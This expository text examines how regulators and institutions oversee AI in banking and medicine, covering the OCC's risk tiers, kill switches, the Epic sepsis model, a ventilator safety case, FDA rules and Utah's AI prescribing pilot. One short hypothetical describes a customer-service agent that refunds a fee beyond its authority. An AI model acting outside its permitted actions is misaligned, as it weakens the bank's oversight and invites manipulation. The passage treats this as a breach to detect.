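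Examiners can sort uses of AI into four tiers. In Tier 4, the lowest, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data, according to *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day. Tier 1 is for critical uses in which the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or the bank's finances. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The same language model could therefore move up a tier if the bank removed the loan officer who makes the final decision. No tier comes with a fixed set of controls, so two banks may protect the same Tier 1 system quite differently.

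The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. In either role, the person needs the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or stop an action. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that having to approve many actions may undermine oversight. An employee who has to approve 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Given the experiments on overreliance, adding an explanation to each payment would probably not help much. If the agent sent only its 100 largest or most unusual payments for approval, the employee would have nearly five minutes for each.

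Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that monitoring under the framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Rare events matter because an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day and sends one of them, worth £50,000, to a fraudster is right 99.99 per cent of the time and still loses £50,000 a day. The bank's technical staff may also think the agent is working normally, since nothing has crashed. The framework therefore includes limits on how fast an agent can act, circuit breakers, kill switches and ways to reverse harmful actions. Most of these are the kinds of controls that Knight lacked.

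In the framework, explanation mainly means traceability. The choice of tier depends partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that would satisfy its legal obligations, such as the letters it must send to refused applicants. The OCC also wants banks to keep enough records to reconstruct what an agent did, including its inputs, sources and tools. As with the refused refund described earlier, neither a stated rationale nor a log shows what caused the decision. A bank that relied on either could give an applicant a false reason, so an examiner should ask whether the bank has rerun some refusals with changed inputs.

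The framework is stronger where it does not need explanations. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks describe an agent's permitted actions in terms that staff can test. An action outside those limits may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a customer-service agent has no authority to refund fees but refunds one to a customer who deserved it. A reviewer who read the agent's reasons would probably agree with the refund, but comparing the log with the list of permitted actions would catch the breach every time. The breach matters because the agent's next unauthorised refund may go to someone who has tricked it.

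### How well firms understand their models

Few British firms yet give agents much freedom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, received answers from 196 firms, though most of the detailed results come from 105 of them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80 per cent had deployed agents but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent had or planned agents that make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, which should produce evidence about agents before many of them handle money.

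In the survey, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did for systems from outside suppliers. Suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that mattered most to the firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for those systems. Firms also reported stronger controls before deployment than after it, although systems that nobody can fully test beforehand need the stronger controls after deployment.

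It is hard to say whether understanding has improved. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that in the previous survey, in 2024, nearly half of the firms that used AI only partially understood it. Mutton told MPs that 34 per cent of managers felt they fully understood their models' complexities. The two surveys asked different questions of different firms. All these figures are also self-reported, and a firm may not know that it misunderstands its model.

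A worldwide survey of 300 banking leaders found a similar gap between ambition and control. FT Longitude conducted it with Microsoft and SAS, which sells software for governing models, so the sponsors gain if banks feel unprepared. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63 per cent would use an opaque model if it performed better than an explainable one. Only 19 per cent monitored drift in real time, but a credit model whose outcomes take months hardly needs checking every second. It is more worrying that 42 per cent had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed its limits.

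British firms and regulators have also discussed how to explain generative AI. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting at which a working group defined explainability partly as knowing whether a system is behaving as intended. The group suggested achieving this through methods including human review, adversarial testing and documents that auditors can check. These are good safeguards, but under such a broad definition a bank could use them to meet an explainability requirement and still be unable to say why its model refused an applicant.

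### Waivers for models that banks cannot explain

Regulators have to decide whether banks may use a model that performs well but that nobody can adequately explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a waiver. A bank could use such a model if its performance were "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones, if it fell only a little short of the standard for explanations, and if the risk of the particular use allowed it. In return, the bank would need further safeguards, such as

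- frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether the model's outputs stay consistent under varying conditions;
- continuous monitoring and stronger human oversight;
- circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it proves faulty.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat the models that calculate a bank's capital as a separate case. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and a bank whose model underestimates risk will hold too little. Existing international rules limit this danger with an output floor, under which a bank's own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas imply £100 million of capital and the bank's models imply £50 million, the bank must hold about £72.5 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter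 floor for AI models that are hard to explain, or allowing them only for certain kinds of risk. If the floor were 90 per cent, the bank would hold at least £90 million however badly its model underestimated risk. But even a very good model could then reduce the bank's capital by at most 10 per cent, which may not repay the cost of building it.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about models from outside suppliers than Japan's regulator, which allows validation on the best information available. Under the UAE's 2022 standards, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, a bank must not consider such a model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. This gives banks a strong reason to demand information from suppliers, and they cannot use a supplier's refusal as an excuse. Taken literally, though, the rule would exclude almost any language model that a bank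 rents, because even the developers do not fully understand those models. Meeting the rule also does not show that a model is good, since a bank can fully understand a poor one.

The waiver is the better approach where results are known soon and a limit can cap losses, as in detecting card fraud. For lending, the waiver depends on evidence that is hard to get. Suppose a bank believes that its complex model would cut defaults from 4 to 3.5 per cent. It would need about 23,000 loans under each model and a year's wait to have a good chance of confirming this in a live trial. The proposed safeguards would not make up for missing evidence. A model that always refuses the self-employed would pass a consistency test, and a circuit breaker would not have stopped the loans to the comparison website's customers, because nothing about them looked extreme.

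The bank would also not know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a regulator could require it, as a condition of the waiver, to lend to a small random sample of them. If the bank made 200 such loans of £5,000 each and a fifth of the borrowers repaid nothing, it would lose £200,000, less whatever interest the others paid. A large bank that expects the complex model to earn it millions could afford that.

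## Medical systems

Hospitals often buy models developed on other hospitals' patients. A buyer may admit sicker people, use different scanners or order blood tests at different times, so good results elsewhere are weak evidence of safety. Treatment also changes the outcomes that a hospital would use to judge a model, as with the readmission and pneumonia models described earlier.

### The Epic sepsis model

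Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, offered a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. It had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published that year, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.63.

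Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight stays with alerts did not involve sepsis. Alerts are most useful when doctors have been slow to treat, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Part of the gap between the two AUROCs may come from different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had relied on billing codes and Wong and colleagues also used clinical criteria.

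Later work suggests that the model depended partly on what doctors had already noticed. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues examined about 77,000 Michigan patients. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order this test when they suspect a serious infection.

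An explanation might have raised this suspicion earlier. The model was a penalised logistic regression, so a doctor who read the weights could have asked whether some inputs only recorded a colleague's concern. But the model was proprietary, so doctors weren't free to examine it. Finding the fault and a likely cause didn't require an explanation. Michigan found the fault by comparing predictions with outcomes, and Kamran and colleagues found the likely cause by changing which predictions they counted.

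Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't show how well the current version works. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it won't by itself stop a model from relying on doctors' orders. Hospitals should therefore still check the accuracy of predictions made before anyone suspected sepsis.

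### A safety case for a ventilator model

The ventilator study by Jia and colleagues tests in more detail what explanations can contribute before a hospital uses a model. Their model uses 25 facts about an intensive-care patient, such as age, blood pressure and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready to come off the ventilator in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but if they wait too long, the patient suffers longer and has a higher risk of complications such as pneumonia. Because of these two hazards, the safety requirement is that the prediction be timely.

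The team chose a convolutional neural network, which had an AUROC of 0.923. Logistic regression scored 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. By these figures, an interpretable model would have been much less accurate, unlike in most of Rudin's examples. However, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and usually beats a single one, scored only 0.748, so the alternatives may not have been well tuned. The team also did not report trying the kind of additive model that did well on pneumonia.

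The first explanation method helped to decide which patients to train on. Some patients need the tube again within 48 hours, and the team worried that their records would teach the network to recommend removal too early. They trained one network without these patients and one with them, then picked a test patient about whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly advised continued ventilation. For the other network, the team estimated how much each training case had contributed to the error, using an influence function:

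influence of case z on the error = −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) describes how the error on case z changes as the network's internal numbers change, and g(test) does the same for the test patient. H describes how sharply the error on all the training cases curves as those numbers change, which affects how far they would shift if one case were given more weight. A positive result means that giving z more weight would increase the error on the test patient. The formula saves the team from retraining the network for each case they might remove.

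Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube again, and the team left such patients out. This is weak evidence, because if a fifth of the training cases were of this kind, about three would appear among any 15 by chance. The team also looked at only one test patient, chosen from those on whom the two networks disagreed. Comparing how often each network wrongly recommended removal across all the test patients would have answered the question better, without using an explanation.

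The second method, DeepLIFT, gives each input a share of the output by comparing the patient with a reference patient. The team averaged the shares over the whole dataset. Sedation had the largest share, followed by the concentration of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age had shares near zero. Clinicians thought this ranking was sensible, and it matched a published checklist for weaning patients.

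That is reasonable evidence that the network does not rely on a crude shortcut. But doctors control several of the top-ranked inputs, and they reduce sedation and change the ventilator's mode when preparing to remove the tube. A network that had learned to predict what doctors were about to do could produce the same ranking. If doctors in the training hospital usually waited a day too long, the network could learn the same delay, and every clinician who read the ranking might still approve it.

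The third method produced counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, and a score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. Three imagined versions of her scored below 0.5, and even the closest differed from her in five inputs. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for this patient, since no small change reversed the advice, but they add that one patient is not enough. The software doesn't prove that five is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the advice. A hospital could test changes to two inputs at a time, because 25 inputs form 300 pairs, and trying ten values of each input in every pair would take 30,000 runs.

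The details of these counterfactuals are more troubling than their number. In two of the three, the imagined patient has completed a breathing trial but is still receiving 100 per cent oxygen, and the network would advise removing the tube. Doctors normally wait until a patient needs much less oxygen, often 40 or 50 per cent. The network may have a dangerous fault, or the software may have invented a patient unlike any in the records, since doctors seldom attempt a breathing trial on pure oxygen. Testing the network on the records of real patients who were receiving pure oxygen would help to show which explanation is right. The team produced the counterfactuals for another purpose, but they give a knowledgeable reader something to investigate.

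The team then arranged its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The main claim is that the model meets the requirement for timely predictions. This claim depends on narrower claims, each of which needs evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap that the team left open |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | The whole claim |
| The choice of a neural network is justified | Comparison of AUROCs | None stated |
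| Training respected the safety requirement | Influential cases | Other training choices |
| The software is correctly built | None in this study | The whole claim |
| Predictions rest on sound clinical factors | Averaged DeepLIFT shares, medical literature and clinicians' opinions | None stated |
| Small changes don't reverse the advice | Counterfactuals for one patient | Many more patients |

Explanations support three of the six claims, and at least two of those only partially. Jia and colleagues therefore judge explanations "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and expect that a model like theirs will often need clinical trials before use. No hospital had used their model. The safety case is still useful because a hospital manager can quickly see from it that nobody has yet shown the data to be suitable, which the manager could not tell from an AUROC of 0.923 alone.

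### What the FDA requires

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check its advice for themselves. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the guidance in which the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, interprets this exemption. To qualify, the maker must intend the software to

- work without analysing medical images or signals such as heart traces;
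- display or analyse medical information;
- support a health professional's decision without directing it;
- let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody relies primarily on the software.

Under the last condition, a doctor's ability to review the advice replaces the regulator's review of the product, which puts something close to the argument for explanations into law. FDA recommends that makers meet this condition by describing the software's purpose, inputs and method in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of validation. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. The agency thinks doctors will benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it doesn't require any particular explanation method. This is sensible because doctors have no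 way to check a Shapley share, though they can look up a missing laboratory result.

Makers had struggled with the 2022 version of the guidance. Its disclosure requirements seemed virtually impossible to meet, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The 2026 version lets makers use other approaches, as long as the professional can still review the basis independently.

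Software for urgent decisions cannot use the exemption. FDA reasons that doctors making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and tend to rely more on automated advice. It would not enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary facts, but it would if the same software predicted trouble within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't set a threshold for "time-critical". A model that predicts whether a patient can come off a ventilator in the next hour would probably count as time-critical.

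The exclusion fits the experiments on overreliance, but they don't support all the assumptions behind the exemption itself. The exemption depends on what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, not on whether doctors catch errors, and FDA suggests only that some developers may need usability tests. In the JAMA trial, biased models misled clinicians even though there was no emergency and they could see heat maps that pointed to the fault. A better rule would grant the exemption only if the maker showed that doctors reject a reasonable share of planted errors.

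For software that does count as a device, a 2022 law lets makers get planned changes approved in advance. The maker sends the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely risks. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A maker could, for example, get permission to retrain an X-ray model every year on images from new scanners, provided each version scores at least as well as the last on a fixed test.

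This avoids a long review for each minor improvement. But a plan that checks only the average score could let a new fault through, so plans should also include tests on separate groups of patients and on images with known shortcuts.

After release, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Reporting works well when a pump catches fire but poorly when a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, because staff may see only a patient who became very ill, as patients with sepsis often do. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it did not consider incident reports sufficient.

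### How much hospitals and makers monitor

In 2023, 65 per cent of US hospitals used predictive models, according to *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025). Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Most hospitals got their models from the company that supplied their records software. Hospitals that had more money or built their own models were more likely to run checks.

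The next year's survey looks better. The US health department's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among these, 82 per cent evaluated accuracy, 74 per cent evaluated bias and 79 per cent did some evaluation or monitoring after deployment. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show what happened when a model did badly. They also don't show how often hospitals checked their models, so they don't distinguish a hospital that checked one model once from one that compares predictions with outcomes every month. Kopanitsa's four clinical systems all got worse without anyone altering them, which suggests that a single check after installation is not enough.

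Makers' monitoring is harder to measure, but recalls give some indication of it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues studied 950 devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. An early recall may mean that the maker was monitoring carefully, but it also means that the evidence gathered before release did not reveal the problem. A device may have no recalls because it is safe or because nobody has checked it.

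### Utah's prescribing pilot

Most of the systems above advise a doctor. In Utah, an app from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments since 5 October 2026, in a pilot that reduces the doctor's role as it goes on. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the software scores the acne from clear to severe, then uses the score and the patient's health details to choose from eight creams and gels.

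According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot has three stages.

1. Two doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. This stage covers the first 100 patients.
2. The app sends prescriptions itself and doctors review all of them afterwards, once a week. This stage covers about the next 400 patients.
3. Doctors review at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, as well as every case that involves a reported harm or a clinical disagreement.

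The state describes the last stage as a monthly sample, though some early reports, including KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, described it as weekly.

To move to the next stage, the app must agree with the doctors in at least 95 per cent of cases and must never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that requires it to block the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor. Any severe harm must be reported to the state within 24 hours and puts every prescription back under a doctor's review. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the state has waived only its own enforcement of certain rules, so patients can still sue and federal law still applies. The app probably doesn't qualify for the federal exemption for decision support because it analyses images and serves patients directly,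 though the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for some low-risk software.

The first two stages cover few cases. If doctors find no serious error in 100 cases, the 3/n bound shows only that the rate of serious errors is below about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without one, the rate is below about 0.6 per cent, which could still mean almost six serious errors in every 1,000 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for a cream whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for a heart drug. For the cream, the limited list of drugs does more for safety than the 500 reviews do.

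The 95 per cent requirement is also easier to pass than it looks. If doctors would disagree with 8 per cent of the app's prescriptions in the long run, the app would still have about an 18 per cent chance of drawing five or fewer disagreements in 100 cases. And if only ten people who should trigger a hard stop use the app during the first stage, catching all ten shows only that it misses fewer than about 26 per cent of such people. Engineers can use thousands of invented patients to test the rules, but not to test whether a real patient will mention a pregnancy.

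Nolla's other evidence comes from testing. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, its chief medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the app agreed with doctors in over 96 per cent of cases in internal tests. At exactly 96 per cent, there would be 400 disagreements in 10,000 cases. The state would learn more from how many of those 400 could have hurt someone than from the percentage.

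Utah had already tightened the rules of an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions written by doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) answers a letter of concern that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed in April. The state kept the pilot going but removed two drugs. It also now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before oversight is reduced. This is a real improvement, because if the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, 25 prescriptions without an error would have shown only that the error rate in a given group was below about 11 per cent.

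The board had complained that nobody consulted it. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews, according to HealthDay.

### What an explanation would add to each prescription

Suppose each prescription came with a short statement saying that the patient has moderate acne and oily skin, reports no pregnancy or allergies, and should therefore use a particular gel. If the app follows fixed rules that doctors approved, this statement could describe exactly how it chose the gel. A reviewer could check the statement against the rules, but a program could do that faster and for every patient.

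The severity score is difficult to explain because the app derives it from photographs. Telling a doctor that the acne is "moderate" only repeats the output, and a heat map over the face would probably highlight the spots whether or not the score was right. The reviewing doctor has the same photographs and can judge the severity in a few seconds, so an explanation would do little to make the review easier. It may even do harm if a plausible reason makes the doctor more willing to agree. The state could avoid this by having doctors choose a treatment before they see the app's choice, so that the agreement rate measures how often two separate opinions match.

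A pharmacist might find the statement more useful. Holland & Knight report that pharmacies can identify the app's prescriptions from the record. If the record also listed the facts behind the choice, a pharmacist who had recently filled the patient's prescription for prenatal vitamins could question the claim that she wasn't pregnant. The pharmacist wouldn't need to understand the model to do this.

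The statements could also help the state, which sees many cases. If the share of patients the app scored as "severe" halved after a software update, someone should find out why before more patients go without a referral. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already requires companies to report hard stops and how often they pass patients to a doctor, and outside auditors review the decision logs. Counting the recorded reasons would take little extra work, but the auditors would have to rerun the app with changed inputs to check that the reasons were true.

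### What a monthly sample can miss

A 10 per cent sample is good at finding common faults. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes 5 per cent of them wrong. A monthly check of 100 will include about five bad ones, but 50 patients will have received one by the end of the month. A weekly sample of 25 would take about the same amount of doctors' time and have a 72 per cent chance of including a bad one in the first week. In this case, the weekly schedule in the early reports would be better than the monthly one that Utah adopted.

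Rare faults take much longer to appear. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a month's sample has roughly one chance in ten of including a case. Reviewers would need about ten months on average to see the first, and the pilot lasts only a year. Patients may report a bad reaction sooner, and Nolla asks them to check in every week. But someone who gets a rash and cancels the app may never tell the company, so it should contact some of the people who leave.

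A fault that affects only a small group of patients could also stay below the threshold. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so an app that scores photographs might underrate acne in patients with dark skin. If these patients make up 2 per cent of users, a monthly sample of 100 will include about two of them. Even if the app treated a fifth of the group wrongly, reviewers would have only a 36 per cent chance of seeing an error each month. One error in the sample would still leave agreement at 99 per cent. Doctors could review more patients from small groups if the company records which patients belong to them.

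More reviews of the same kind won't find errors that the reviewer shares with the app. If a patient has another skin disease that looks like acne in photographs, or forgets to mention a medicine, the doctor may agree with the app and both will be wrong. A true explanation of the app's choice wouldn't reveal the error, because it would rest on the same photographs and answers, but an examination in person could. HealthDay puts a typical dermatologist's visit at $150 to $300, so examining 100 randomly chosen patients would cost $15,000 to $30,000. If the dermatologists found no serious errors, the state could say that the rate of serious errors was below about 3 per cent, including those that can't be seen on a screen.
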